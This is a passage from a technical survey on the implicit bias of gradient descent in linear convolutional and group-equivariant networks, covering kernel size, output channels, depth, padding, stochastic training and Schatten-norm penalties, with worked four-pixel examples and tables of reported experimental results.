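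In simulations of two-layer networks trained on three examples, those with large initial weights first approached the solution with the largest ℓ2 margin, then moved gradually to the one with the largest ℓ1 margin. Networks with small initial weights moved more directly to the ℓ1 solution. On one dataset, several predictors shared the largest ℓ1 margin, and the scale of the initial weights affected which of them training reached.

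### Large steps and noisy gradients

Engineers usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few randomly chosen examples, and with steps too large for gradient flow to be a reliable model. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed both effects in two-layer diagonal networks with a squared loss. If training converges to a perfect fit, the solution is approximately the one that gradient flow would reach from a different starting scale. For coordinate i, with step size γ, this effective scale is given by

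α∞[i]² = α[i]² exp(−Σₜ q(γ gₜ[i])),

where gₜ[i] is the gradient at step t and q(u) is close to u² for small u. Larger steps therefore shrink the effective scale, which by itself favours sparse solutions.

However, the scales can shrink unevenly. When they are small but unequal, training minimizes a weighted norm, approximately Σᵢ ln(1/α∞[i]) |β[i]|. The coordinates with the largest gradients receive the heaviest penalty because their scales shrink the most. Under full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, these tend to be the coordinates that a sparse solution needs.

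Random sampling evens this out. Let δ be the remaining error in β, and let the inputs be independent standard normal numbers. For coordinate i, the average squared gradient from one random example is then ‖δ‖₂² + 2δ[i]², where the large first term is the same for every coordinate. With plenty of data, the squared full-batch gradient is about δ[i]², without that shared term. Even and colleagues tested stochastic and full-batch gradient descent on 20 examples with 30 coordinates, three of which mattered. Larger steps improved the stochastic solutions and worsened the full-batch ones, and both effects were strongest just below the step size at which training diverges.

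In a convolutional network the coordinates are frequencies. Photographs have much more power at low frequencies than at high ones, so sampling noise would probably shrink the scales unequally.

García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyze stochastic gradient descent without letting the step size shrink to zero. They show that with many coordinates the noise averages out, so the error follows a predictable curve. For one standard parametrization and a small enough constant step, they prove that the error of a continuous-time model of the algorithm falls exponentially with high probability. Each step in their setting uses a fresh example from a normal distribution, so if the inputs vary in every direction, only one predictor has zero error. The theorem therefore concerns the speed of training and doesn't address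 which predictor training selects when many fit the data perfectly.

### Deeper networks have many stationary points

For more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the minimization of ‖β̂‖_(2/L). With one training example of label +1, β̂ is stationary if its score is 1 and, at every frequency where β̂[k] is nonzero, it has the same phase as x̂[k] and satisfies

|β̂[k]| = c |x̂[k]|^(−L/(L−2))

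for a common constant c. Frequencies where β̂[k] is zero face no condition at all. The reason is that |β̂[k]|^(2/L) has an infinite slope at zero, so introducing a small amount of a new frequency always costs more than it saves.

Every set of frequencies present in the image therefore supports a stationary point, as long as the set contains D − k whenever it contains k. The four-pixel example has seven such points, listed here for L = 4 with the value of the induced regularizer R(β) = 4 Σₖ |β̂[k]|^(1/2) at each.

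| Frequencies in use | β̂ | R(β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1/3, 0, 0, 0) | 2.31 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 4.00 |
| 0, 2 | (1/12, 0, 3/4, 0) | 4.62 |
| 1, 3 | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) | 5.66 |
| 0, 1, 3 | (1/21, 3/7, 0, 3/7) | 6.11 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 6.93 |
| all | (1/30, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 7.30 |

The last predictor uses every frequency and gives the least weight to the strongest one. Because the square root is concave, it has the largest R of all predictors with nonnegative Fourier coefficients and a score of 1. The theorem for deep networks alone is therefore compatible with the solution in the table that uses the most frequencies and has the largest R.

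Training reaches the dense solution only from a special start. Suppose that all L layers have the same positive coefficient a[k] at frequency k. Under gradient flow, a[k] then grows at a relative rate proportional to x̂[k] a[k]^(L−2). At the dense solution with L = 4, each layer has a[k]² = |β̂[k]|^(1/2), so the relative rates are proportional to 3 × √(1/30) for the constant frequency and √0.3 for the others. These values are equal (about 0.548), so all coefficients grow in proportion and the network's direction stays fixed. This solution is unstable because a coefficient that starts slightly larger grows relatively faster, and its lead widens until its frequency dominates. From a generic start of this kind, the network therefore approaches a predictor with a single wave unless two waves tie exactly.

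Which wave dominates depends on the image and the initial weights. In a two-layer network, the relative rate is x̂[k], so the strongest frequency eventually dominates whatever the initial sizes. In a deeper network with L layers, a frequency with a third of the constant frequency's strength can overtake it if its initial coefficient in each layer is larger by a factor of more than 3^(1/(L−2)). This threshold is 3 for three layers, 1.73 for four and 1.15 for ten. Equal initial coefficients favour the best solution in this example, but small differences between them matter more as depth increases.

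Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended this kind of analysis to regression with many examples and to layers that start at different sizes. When the initial scale approaches zero, each coordinate has a "distance" to cover, which depends only on the proportions of its initial weights, and a "speed", which is the correlation of its input with the remaining error. The coordinate with the shortest travel time grows first. The network then adjusts the coordinates already in use to reduce the loss, while the others hardly move. Those others then continue covering their distances at new speeds.

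They proved that this process ends at the minimum of an ℓ1 norm weighted by the distances. The initial proportions therefore influence which sparse solution a deep network finds, even when the initial weights are vanishingly small. The theorem covers real-valued diagonal networks, so it applies most directly to convolutional networks with even images and kernels.

In classification with several examples, a small initial scale can even be a disadvantage. Moroshko and colleagues trained three-layer diagonal networks on small datasets. On one dataset with a poor local minimum, networks with small initial weights converged to that minimum, while those with large initial weights eventually moved towards the predictor with the largest ℓ_(2/3) margin.

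### How much training is enough

The limiting theorems describe a finite run only once log(1/ε) is much larger than α^L. In one of the two-layer simulations of Moroshko and colleagues, a network with an initial scale of 1 had to reach a loss of about 10^(−434) to come close to the ℓ1 solution. At a scale of 100, it had to reach a loss of about 10^(−8700) just to leave the neighbourhood of the ℓ2 solution. Ordinary gradient descent cannot reach such losses in any realistic time, so they divided each gradient by the loss to speed up training. Deeper networks did not need as low a loss. Greater width has the opposite effect. They cite earlier work on regression in which multiplying the width by k was equivalent to multiplying the initial scale by √k.

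Yun and colleagues observed the same gap between theory and practice with two-pixel images. Their formulas accurately predicted the solutions after 5,000 steps in regression with one image and two-layer networks. But in classification with two images, the predictors still depended strongly on the initial weights after two million steps, when the loss was about 10^(−5).

Starting with smaller coefficients lowers the accuracy required but lengthens the early phase of training, especially in deep networks. In the four-pixel classifier with all coefficients starting at 0.01, gradient flow on the exponential loss takes about 2.9 units of time to raise β̂[0] to 1 with two layers. With four layers it takes about 1,700, because the growth rate is initially proportional to the square of the small coefficients.

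A realistic final loss is 0.00003, which Soudry and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 epochs. If the two-layer, four-pixel network stops training at that loss, the constant frequency is 100 times as strong as the others only if the initial scale was below about 0.12. With an initial scale of 1, it is only 6.5 times as strong, so the predictor is much closer to the ℓ2 solution, where the ratio is 3, than to one with a single frequency.

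## How kernel size, channels, depth and padding change the penalty

The theorems so far apply to kernels as long as the image, but practical image classifiers use much shorter ones, often only three pixels wide. A kernel with K weights cannot set D Fourier coefficients independently when K is smaller than D, so the induced regularizer is no longer R(β) = 2‖β̂‖₁. Jagadeesan and colleagues worked out what replaces it in two-layer networks.

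These networks can still represent every linear predictor, since a kernel with one weight can copy the image. Widening the kernel never raises R(β), because a short kernel is a longer one with zeros at the end.

### Kernels with one or two weights

A kernel with a single weight c has the same Fourier coefficient, c/√D, at every frequency. The dense layer must then have coefficients √D β̂[k]/c, and the sum of squared weights is c² + D‖β‖₂²/c². This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives

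R(β) = 2√D ‖β‖₂ for K = 1.

A one-weight kernel therefore creates no preference for any frequency. The factor √D comes from the 1/√D in the definition of convolution.

For a kernel (c₀, c₁), the squared magnitude of the Fourier coefficient at frequency k is

|ŵ₁[k]|² = (c₀² + c₁²)(1 + α cos(2πk/D)) / D, where α = 2c₀c₁/(c₀² + c₁²).

The number α lies between −1 and 1. At α = 1 the two weights are equal, and the kernel averages neighbouring pixels and so passes coarse patterns. At α = −1 they are opposite, and the kernel subtracts neighbours and passes fine patterns. At α = 0 one weight is zero, which is the one-weight case again. Choosing the cheapest dense layer for each α, and then the best α, gives the induced regularizer for K = 2:

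R(β) = 2√D · √( inf Σₖ |β̂[k]|² / (1 + α cos(2πk/D)) ), with the infimum over −1 < α < 1.

The same α applies to all frequencies. Consider predictors with ‖β‖₂ = 1. The constant pattern has a penalty of 2√D/√2, because α can approach 1, and strict alternation has the same penalty with α near −1. A predictor with half its energy in each of these two patterns has the full penalty of 2√D, because any α that lowers the penalty for one pattern raises it for the other by at least as much. A single α can give two neighbouring frequencies most of the reduction. Jagadeesan and colleagues take this as a hint of band-pass structure, meaning that the network favours a range of frequencies over isolated ones.

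Unlike the full-width penalty, the two-weight penalty depends on which frequencies a predictor uses. It is reduced equally for coarse and fine patterns, but not for a wave halfway between them, where the cosine is zero. A kernel needs at least three weights to favour that wave, for example (1, 0, −1).

### The four-pixel example at every kernel size

For x = (3, 1, 1, 1) the cosine takes the values 1, 0, −1 and 0. At a fixed α, the cheapest predictor with a score of 1 has β̂[k] proportional to (1 + α cos(2πk/D)) x̂[k], and the sum in the formula equals

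1 / (9(1 + α) + 1 + (1 − α) + 1) = 1 / (12 + 8α).

This is smallest at α = 1, so the minimizer is β̂ = (0.3, 0.05, 0, 0.05), or β = (0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15) in pixel space.

The 8 in the denominator is the inner product of x with a copy of itself shifted by one pixel, (1, 1, 1, 3). Yun and colleagues proved that the sign of this autocorrelation also decides the outcome of training. Write x← and x→ for x shifted by one pixel to the left and to the right, with wrap-around. For a two-layer network with a two-weight kernel and one training example of label +1, gradient flow makes β converge in direction to

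- 2x + x← + x→ if the autocorrelation is positive, which is a blurred (low-pass) version of x
- 2x − x← − x→ if it is negative, which is a sharpened (high-pass) version

In the example, the first formula gives (8, 6, 4, 6), which is 40 times the β above. The alternating image (3, −1, 1, −1) has an autocorrelation of −8, and its predictor is β̂ = (0, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05). The theorem's condition on the starting weights holds here when the dense layer starts at zero and the two kernel weights start with different magnitudes.

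Jagadeesan and colleagues restate the condition with x reversed instead of shifted by one pixel. The two versions agree for x = (3, 1, 1, 1) but not in general. For x = (2, 2, 0, −1), the dot product of x with its shifted copy is 2, and with its reversed copy it is −4. The predictor in this case is low-pass, as the shifted version implies.

With several examples, the autocorrelation of each image no longer determines which α minimizes the penalty. In the earlier pair, (3, 1, 1, 1) with label +1 and (1, 3, 1, 1) with label −1, both images have an autocorrelation of 8, but the two-weight penalty is smallest at α = −1 because the images differ mainly in fine detail. The minimizer is β = (1/2, −1/2, 1/6, −1/6), which lies between the one-weight solution (1/2, −1/2, 0, 0) and the full-width solution (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2).

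Yun and colleagues' theorem for a single example covers every two-layer linear network, so it also applies to longer kernels. Training converges to the kernel with the highest score for its norm. This is the leading eigenvector of a K × K matrix whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of x with itself shifted by |i − j| pixels. For x = (3, 1, 1, 1), the matrix has 12 on the diagonal and 8 everywhere else, so for every K the best kernel has equal weights.

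| K | β̂ | Ratio of β̂[0] to β̂[1] | R(β) at this kernel size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.250, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083) | 3 | 1.15 |
| 2 | (0.300, 0.050, 0, 0.050) | 6 | 0.89 |
| 3 | (0.321, 0.012, 0.012, 0.012) | 27 | 0.76 |
| 4 | (0.333, 0, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.67 |

Short kernels weaken the other frequencies without removing most of them, even with larger datasets. At a stationary point, β̂[k] is proportional to |ŵ₁[k]|² ẑ[k], where z is the weighted sum of training examples that sets the direction of the gradient. The transform of a kernel with K weights is a polynomial of degree K − 1, so it is zero at K − 1 frequencies at most. On a row of 32 pixels, a three-weight kernel can therefore remove at most two of the 32 frequencies, apart from any that already cancel in z.

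### Why extra output channels change nothing

A convolution layer normally contains many kernels. Each one produces its own filtered copy of the image, called an output channel, and the dense layer has separate weights for each channel. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that when the input has a single channel, such as a row of grey pixels, R(β) doesn't depend on the number of output channels C. Extra output channels then add weights and more ways to represent a predictor, but they don't lower R(β).

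They start by rewriting the minimization. R(β) is hard to compute because kernel weights and dense weights multiply each other, which makes the problem non-convex. With one output channel, the weights of both layers form a column s of K + D numbers, and Z is the matrix s sᵀ. With C channels, Z is a sum of C such matrices. The sum of squared weights is the trace of Z, and every β̂[k] is a linear function of its entries, so the problem is linear in Z except for the requirement that Z have rank at most C.

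Without that requirement, the problem becomes a semidefinite program, which minimizes a linear function over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, under linear constraints. Standard algorithms solve such programs efficiently. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that some optimal Z always has rank one, so dropping the requirement does not lower the minimum. R(β) therefore has the same value for every C, can be computed exactly, and is a norm at every kernel size.

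A single channel suffices because several kernels can merge into one. The kernels affect the penalty only through their total power at each frequency, S[k] = Σ |ŵ₁[k]|², summed over channels, since the smallest possible sum of squared weights in the dense layer is Σₖ |β̂[k]|²/S[k]. A single kernel whose power equals S[k] at every frequency can therefore replace them all without increasing the penalty. For example, the averaging kernel (1, 1) and the differencing kernel (1, −1) together have constant power across frequencies, and the single kernel (2, 0) has the same power and the same sum of squares.

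To show that such a kernel always exists, Jagadeesan and colleagues turn each kernel a into a polynomial p(z) = a[0] + a[1]z + a[2]z² + …. Its power at a frequency is, up to a constant, p(z)p(1/z) at a point z on the unit circle. Let Q(z) be the sum of two such expressions. Exchanging z and 1/z leaves Q unchanged, so its nonzero roots come in pairs r and 1/r. Neither expression can be negative on the unit circle, so any root of Q there has even multiplicity. Taking one root from each pair, and keeping complex conjugates together, gives a real polynomial of degree at most K − 1. Its coefficients, suitably scaled, are the merged kernel. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) had already shown that C has no effect above a threshold, but that threshold depends on the data and can be as large as the training set.

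The semidefinite program also leads to bounds for intermediate kernel sizes:

- 2√(D/K) ‖β‖₂ ≤ R(β) ≤ 2√D ‖β‖₂
- 2‖β̂‖₁ ≤ R(β) ≤ 2√⌈D/K⌉ ‖β̂‖₁

A small K therefore keeps the penalty within a factor of √K of the ℓ2 norm, and a K comparable to D keeps it close to the Fourier-ℓ1 norm. At the two extremes, the penalty is 2√(D/K) ‖β‖₂ for a constant predictor, which falls as K grows, and 2√D ‖β‖₂ at every kernel size for a predictor that uses one pixel.

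Jagadeesan and colleagues' formulas for one-weight and full-width kernels extend to two-dimensional images. They say all their results do, but the merging of kernels does not, because polynomials in two variables don't factor in the same way as polynomials in one. For example, on an image at least three pixels wide and high, two 2 × 2 kernels, one averaging horizontal pairs and one averaging vertical pairs, can represent a predictor with weight 4 on one pixel and 1 on each of its four neighbours. Their penalty is the full-width value, 2‖β̂‖₁. To match it, a single 2 × 2 kernel would need the same power spectrum as the pair, but its four weights would then have to satisfy contradictory equations, so its penalty is higher. In two dimensions, C is guaranteed not to matter only from C = K upwards, where K counts all the weights in a kernel. This follows from their result that every optimal Z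 has rank at most K.

### Colour images

A colour photograph has three input channels, and the predictor becomes a matrix B with one column of D weights per colour. Each output channel now has a separate kernel for every colour and adds up the results. Let M be the number of input channels. Jagadeesan and colleagues found closed formulas for the two extreme kernel sizes:

- For K = 1, R(B) = 2√D ‖B‖\*, where the nuclear norm ‖B‖\* is the sum of the singular values of B. This requires at least min(M, D) output channels.
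- For K = D, R(B) = 2 Σₖ √(Σₘ |B̂[k, m]|²), which is twice the ℓ2,1 norm of the Fourier coefficients. One output channel is enough.

A one-weight kernel only mixes the colours, so a predictor with a single output channel applies one spatial pattern to one mixture of colours and has rank one. The nuclear norm favours predictors that combine few of these patterns. The ℓ2,1 norm instead groups the colours at each frequency, so it favours few frequencies but doesn't favour few colours within a frequency.

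The difference is visible in predictors for two colours, each with one wave of equal strength per colour and squared weights that add up to 1. (The waves exclude the constant pattern and strict alternation, which have only one Fourier coefficient each.)

| Waves in the two colours | Nuclear norm (K = 1) | Fourier-ℓ2,1 norm (K = D) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1.41 |
| Same frequency, shifted by a quarter cycle | 1.41 | 1.41 |
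| Different frequencies | 1.41 | 2 |

The ordinary Fourier-ℓ1 norm is 2 for all three. Full-width kernels therefore encourage the colours to share frequencies but let each colour have its own phase, while one-weight kernels encourage the colours to share the whole pattern.

With several input channels, the number of output channels does matter when it is small. A network with C output channels can only represent matrices of rank up to K · C, so it needs K · C ≥ min(M, D) to represent every predictor. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that R(B) stops depending on C once C ≥ M · K, and they conjecture that C ≥ M is enough. For a row of colour pixels and three-weight kernels, the proof requires at least nine output channels and the conjecture at least three.

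### What trained networks do

Jagadeesan and colleagues tested these predictions by training two-layer networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 128 greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels from MNIST. They started from small random weights, trained on the exponential loss until it reached 10^(−6), and rescaled the weights so that the lowest score in the training set was 1. The sum of squared weights is then an upper estimate of the induced regularizer. The table gives means over 10 runs for linear networks and medians over 5 runs for ReLU networks.

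| Network | C | 1 × 1 | 3 × 3 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 10.28 | 4.50 | 3.32 | 3.15 | 2.84 |
| Linear | 8 | 10.28 | 4.50 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.72 |
| ReLU, no biases | 1 | 11.41 | 5.16 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 3.52 |
| ReLU, no biases | 8 | 11.42 | 5.16 | 3.97 | 3.74 | 3.50 |
| ReLU with biases | 1 | 10.58 | 4.95 | 3.88 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| ReLU with biases | 8 | 10.58 | 4.95 | 3.88 | 3.70 | 3.44 |

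Increasing the number of channels eightfold changes the result by at most about 4%, whereas kernel size changes it more than threefold. About three quarters of the fall occurs between 1 × 1 and 3 × 3. The near-perfect agreement at 3 × 3 suggests that the two-dimensional exception to the merging argument has little effect on these digits. No theorem covers the ReLU rows, so their independence from C is only an observation. Those rows also measure only the size of the weights, not which frequencies the ReLU networks use.

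Among five runs of a bias-free ReLU network with one 1 × 1 kernel, four ended at 11.412 and one at 109.471. Jagadeesan and colleagues suspect that the outlier converged to a stationary point that is not a minimum, so they report medians.

In plots for the linear networks, the Fourier coefficients of the learned predictors were not sparse with 1 × 1 kernels, somewhat sparse with 3 × 3 kernels, and very sparse with 28 × 28 kernels. Predictors from networks with different values of C looked alike except at full kernel width, where several predictors can share the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm.

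The trained networks, however, ended about 10% above the theoretical optimum for one-weight kernels and 30–35% above it for full-width kernels. Solving the margin problems directly gave optima of 9.32 and 2.10, respectively. Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute the gap to slow convergence. They print the two optima the other way round, which can't be right because a wider kernel never has a higher penalty.

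In a further test they placed each digit in the top-left corner of a black 112 × 112 image. With 1 × 1 kernels, the predictor was nonzero only in that corner. As the kernels grew, the nonzero region spread until a repeated pattern covered the whole image. This spread follows from the formula for β̂[k] at a stationary point. In pixel space, the predictor is z blurred by the kernel's autocorrelation, which reaches K − 1 pixels in each direction. A network with wide kernels therefore responds to changes in pixels that were black in every training image.

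The colour experiment used 256 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and dogs, though the main text gives the number as 512. The table lists the sum of squared weights in linear networks with two kinds of padding. Padding determines the values a kernel uses where it extends past the edge of the image.

| Padding | C | 1 × 1 | 3 × 3 | 8 × 8 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 1 | 246.0 | 215.2 | 202.3 | 131.2 |
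| Circular | 2 | 246.3 | 182.8 | 168.4 | 124.7 |
| Circular | 3 | 246.0 | 182.8 | 165.3 | 123.6 |
| Circular | 8 | 245.6 | 182.8 | 164.9 | 123.6 |
| Zero | 1 | 246.0 | 225.6 | 217.1 | 177.1 |
| Zero | 2 | 246.0 | 191.3 | 186.3 | 152.6 |
| Zero | 3 | 245.9 | 191.3 | 182.2 | 154.8 |
| Zero | 8 | 245.3 | 191.4 | 180.3 | 150.9 |

With circular padding and kernels of 3 × 3 or more, the penalty is noticeably higher with one output channel than with three, and going from three to eight makes almost no difference, as the conjecture predicts. With 1 × 1 kernels, one channel is enough, which suggests that the best predictor for these photographs uses nearly the same pattern in every colour. The full-width optimum for this dataset is 82.85, but a trained full-width network got down only to 114.85.

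Jagadeesan and colleagues also compared the patterns in each colour by eye. The directly computed ℓ2,1 solution had more similar patterns across colours than the Fourier-ℓ1 solution, but was somewhat less sparse. In trained networks, the patterns differed more between colours as the kernels grew.

### Zero padding

Image classifiers usually pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around its edges. A zero-padded convolution does not multiply each frequency separately, so the formula β̂[k] = ŵ₁[k] ŵ₂[k] no longer holds exactly. The derivation of every penalty for K > 1 depends on this formula, so it fails too.

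Two results hold under either padding rule. A one-weight kernel never extends past the edge, so R(β) = 2√D ‖β‖₂ in both cases, and the first column of the colour table is almost the same for both. Yun and colleagues' theorem for one training example also applies, because it requires only that the network be linear and have two layers.

The theorem makes the edge effect easy to calculate in the four-pixel example. Suppose a two-weight kernel combines each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, with a zero after the last pixel. The best kernel weights are now in the ratio 1 to 0.45 instead of equal, and the predictor is β = (0.202, 0.175, 0.123, 0.096). Its Fourier coefficients have magnitudes of about (0.298, 0.056, 0.027, 0.056), compared with (0.3, 0.05, 0, 0.05) under circular padding. The predictor is still low-pass, but it no longer completely removes a pattern that alternates from pixel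 to pixel.

Jagadeesan and colleagues expect qualitatively similar behaviour for larger datasets when the padding is small, but they have no proof. Merging kernels also fails at the edges, so the independence from C that they observed with zero padding is an experimental result when there are fewer channels than the theory requires.

The results fit the expectation about small padding. With eight channels, zero padding raises the sum of squared weights by 5% for 3 × 3 kernels, 9% for 8 × 8 and 22% for 20 × 20. If the output is the same size as the 32 × 32 input, the kernel overlaps the padding at 12%, 39% and 83% of positions, respectively. The experiment did not measure the frequency sparsity of the zero-padded predictors.

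### Depth with short kernels

A stack of n kernels with K weights each acts like one kernel of n(K − 1) + 1 weights, so sixteen layers of three-weight kernels can span a row of 32 pixels. They can also reproduce any full-width kernel, because every real polynomial splits into real factors of degree at most two. The penalty still differs from that on a single full-width kernel, because it applies to the individual factors and not to their product.

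For a network with L − 1 circular convolution layers and a dense layer, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives two limits:

L Σₖ |β̂[k]|^(2/L) ≤ R(β) ≤ L D^((L−1)/L) ‖β‖₂^(2/L).

The lower limit is the penalty for full-width kernels, since shorter kernels never give a smaller one. The upper limit is the exact penalty for kernels with a single weight. This penalty depends on β only through its ℓ2 norm, so depth creates no preference among frequencies when the kernels have a single weight.

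With two-weight kernels, depth has a strong effect. In the four-pixel example with n convolution layers, the sum of squared weights is smallest when every kernel averages neighbours. In the frequency domain, the predictor is then proportional to (3 · 2ⁿ, 1, 0, 1), so each extra layer doubles the ratio of the constant-frequency coefficient β̂[0] to β̂[1]. This ratio is 6 with one layer, 12 with two and 24 with three.

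Depth also brings back poor stationary points. With two or more convolution layers, there is a second local minimum in which every kernel subtracts neighbouring values. For n = 2 it gives β̂ = (0, 1/6, 2/3, 1/6). This predictor relies mostly on strict alternation, although alternation is only a third as strong in x as the constant pattern.

Jagadeesan and colleagues left multiple layers and pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs, to future work. In *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021) identified the representation cost for certain sparse linear convolutional networks and for residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. Conversely, they also studied how to design a network whose squared weights induce a chosen penalty, including ℓp norms, group norms and the elastic net, which combines ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties.

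Depth affects a predictor's singular values much as it affects its frequencies. In a fully connected linear network with several outputs, the predictor is a matrix A, and Ongie and Parhi give the penalty on A as a power of the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm, which applies the ℓ2/L formula to the singular values. At L = 2 this is the nuclear norm, which one-weight kernels also induce on colour images. With only one output, A has a single singular value, so sparsity among singular values cannot arise.

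*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) considers the limit of infinite depth. In this limit, R/L for a fully connected linear network tends to the rank of A, which corresponds to the number of frequencies in a full-width convolutional network. Nonlinear networks have no such explicit formula, but the paper shows that their rescaled cost also converges to a notion of rank. *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024) extends the cost to deep nonlinear convolutional networks. The extended cost includes biases as well as weights, and the network only has to match the function on a given set of inputs.

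## Linear networks with symmetries other than translation

An ordinary convolution layer applies one filter at every shift of the image. Engineers also build layers that apply one filter under other transformations, such as quarter turns and mirror reflections, often to process medical and satellite images that have no natural upright position. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2022) works out which predictors gradient descent favours in linear networks made of such layers. Some of the predictor's Fourier coefficients become matrices, and training favours low-rank matrices as well as few frequencies.

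### One filter under every transformation

A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of every member, and every combination of members. The wrap-around shifts of a row of D pixels form a group with D elements, called a cyclic group. The quarter turns and mirror reflections of a square form a group with eight elements.

A group convolution layer for the symmetries of the square applies its filter in all eight orientations and records a result for each. Rotating the image by 90 degrees reorders these results without changing them, a property called equivariance.

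For the theory, Lawrence and colleagues assume that the input x already has one value per group element, just as a row of pixels has one value per shift. The filter w has one weight per element, and the layer computes

(x ⋆ w)(u) = Σᵥ x(uv) w(v),

where uv means "first v, then u". For shifts, uv is just u + v, and the formula is the ordinary cross-correlation up to a constant factor.

In other groups, the order of two operations can matter. One example is the group of six permutations of three objects, which can be pictured as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Three of the permutations are rotations: e (which does nothing), r (a turn by 120 degrees) and r². The other three are reflections: a, ar and ar², where a swaps corners 1 and 2 and leaves corner 3 in place. Doing r and then a moves the corners differently from doing a and then r, so this group is not commutative.

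### Frequencies that are matrices

Shifting a wave multiplies it by a complex number, and two shifts in a row multiply it by the product of two numbers. Numbers give the same product in either order, so they can't describe a group in which order matters, but matrices can. A representation ρ assigns a matrix ρ(u) to each group element so that ρ(uv) = ρ(u)ρ(v). It is irreducible if no change of axes splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. The group Fourier transform has one coefficient for each irreducible representation:

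f̂(ρ) = Σᵤ f(u) ρ(u).

The permutations of three objects have three irreducible representations.

- The trivial one assigns 1 to every permutation, so its coefficient is the sum of all six values.
- The sign representation assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections. Its coefficient is the sum over rotations minus the sum over reflections.
- The two-dimensional one assigns to each permutation the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates or reflects the plane accordingly. Its coefficient is a 2 × 2 matrix.

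The coefficients contain 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 numbers, as many as the input. For example, suppose corner 3 lies on the horizontal axis and x = (2, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0), with values in the order e, r, r², a, ar, ar². The first two coefficients of x are 1 and −1. Because the matrices for r and r² add up to minus the identity, the third is diag(4, 2), the matrix with 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

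The convolution theorem still holds, with matrix products in place of products of numbers. The coefficient of x ⋆ w is x̂(ρ) ŵ(ρ)†, where the dagger marks the conjugate transpose. For a network with L − 1 group convolutions and a dense last layer, the coefficients of the predictor are therefore

β̂(ρ) = ŵ_L(ρ) ⋯ ŵ₂(ρ) ŵ₁(ρ).

Different representations never mix, but the entries within one matrix do.

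### The bias towards few frequencies and low rank

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The Schatten-p norm of a matrix is the ℓp norm of its singular values. For p = 1 it is the nuclear norm, and for p = ∞ it is the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm.

Lawrence and colleagues proved that β converges in direction to a stationary point of this problem:

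minimize [ Σ_ρ d_ρ Σᵢ σᵢ(β̂(ρ))^(2/L) ]^(L/2) subject to yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example n.

Here d_ρ is the size of the matrix β̂(ρ) and the σᵢ are its singular values. The theorem holds for any finite group, given full-width filters with one channel, separable data and the exponential loss. Its assumptions about the convergence of the loss, weights and gradient are the same as those of Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem for ordinary convolution.

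For two-layer networks, the theorem also assumes that, in the limit, the gradient is no stronger along any singular direction than along those that the predictor uses. This assumption rules out cases in which a useful frequency starts at zero and can never grow. Lawrence and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could remove it. A version of the theorem also covers infinite groups, such as all rotations in three dimensions, if the network uses only a finite set of low frequencies.

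For a cyclic group, every d_ρ equals 1, so each coefficient is a single number whose only singular value is its magnitude |β̂[k]|. The quantity to minimize is therefore ‖β̂‖_(2/L), as for ordinary convolution. The same holds for every commutative group, since each is a product of cyclic groups. For these groups, Lawrence and colleagues could apply Yun and colleagues' theorem, which requires weaker assumptions about convergence.

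The singular values appear because each coefficient is a product of L matrices whose entries training can adjust freely, as in a fully connected linear network with several outputs. Splitting a matrix coefficient across two singular directions requires a larger weight norm than using one, just as splitting a predictor across two frequencies does.

The example x = (2, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0) with label +1 shows both effects. Each predictor in the table gives x a score of 1.

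| Predictor β | Coefficients β̂ | Norm for L = 2 | Norm for L = 4 | ‖β‖₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0)/7 | 1/7, −1/7, diag(4/7, 2/7) | 2.0 | 11.1 | **0.38** |
| (6, −3, −3, 2, −1, −1)/20 | 0, 0, diag(0.6, 0.3) | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.39 |
| (2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1)/8 | 0, 0, diag(0.75, 0) | **1.5** | **3.0** | 0.43 |

A fully connected network learns the predictor in the top row, which is proportional to x. Dropping the two 1 × 1 coefficients lowers the Schatten norm, and reducing the remaining matrix to rank one lowers it further. A two-layer group-convolutional network learns the predictor in the bottom row, which has the smallest norm possible for L = 2.

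That predictor's weight is 1/4 for the two permutations that leave corner 3 in place and −1/8 for the four that move it. Each weight is proportional to the horizontal position of corner 3 after the permutation. A rank-one coefficient always gives weights of this form, where the group moves one direction and the weight is proportional to the result's component along one axis.

### What Lawrence and colleagues measured

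Lawrence and colleagues tested the theorem by training group-convolutional, ordinary convolutional and fully connected linear networks, each with three layers, on the same data. The ordinary convolutional network treated the input as a row with wrap-around. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly. They plotted the Schatten norm of the predictor during training, with 95% confidence intervals over 3 to 50 runs.

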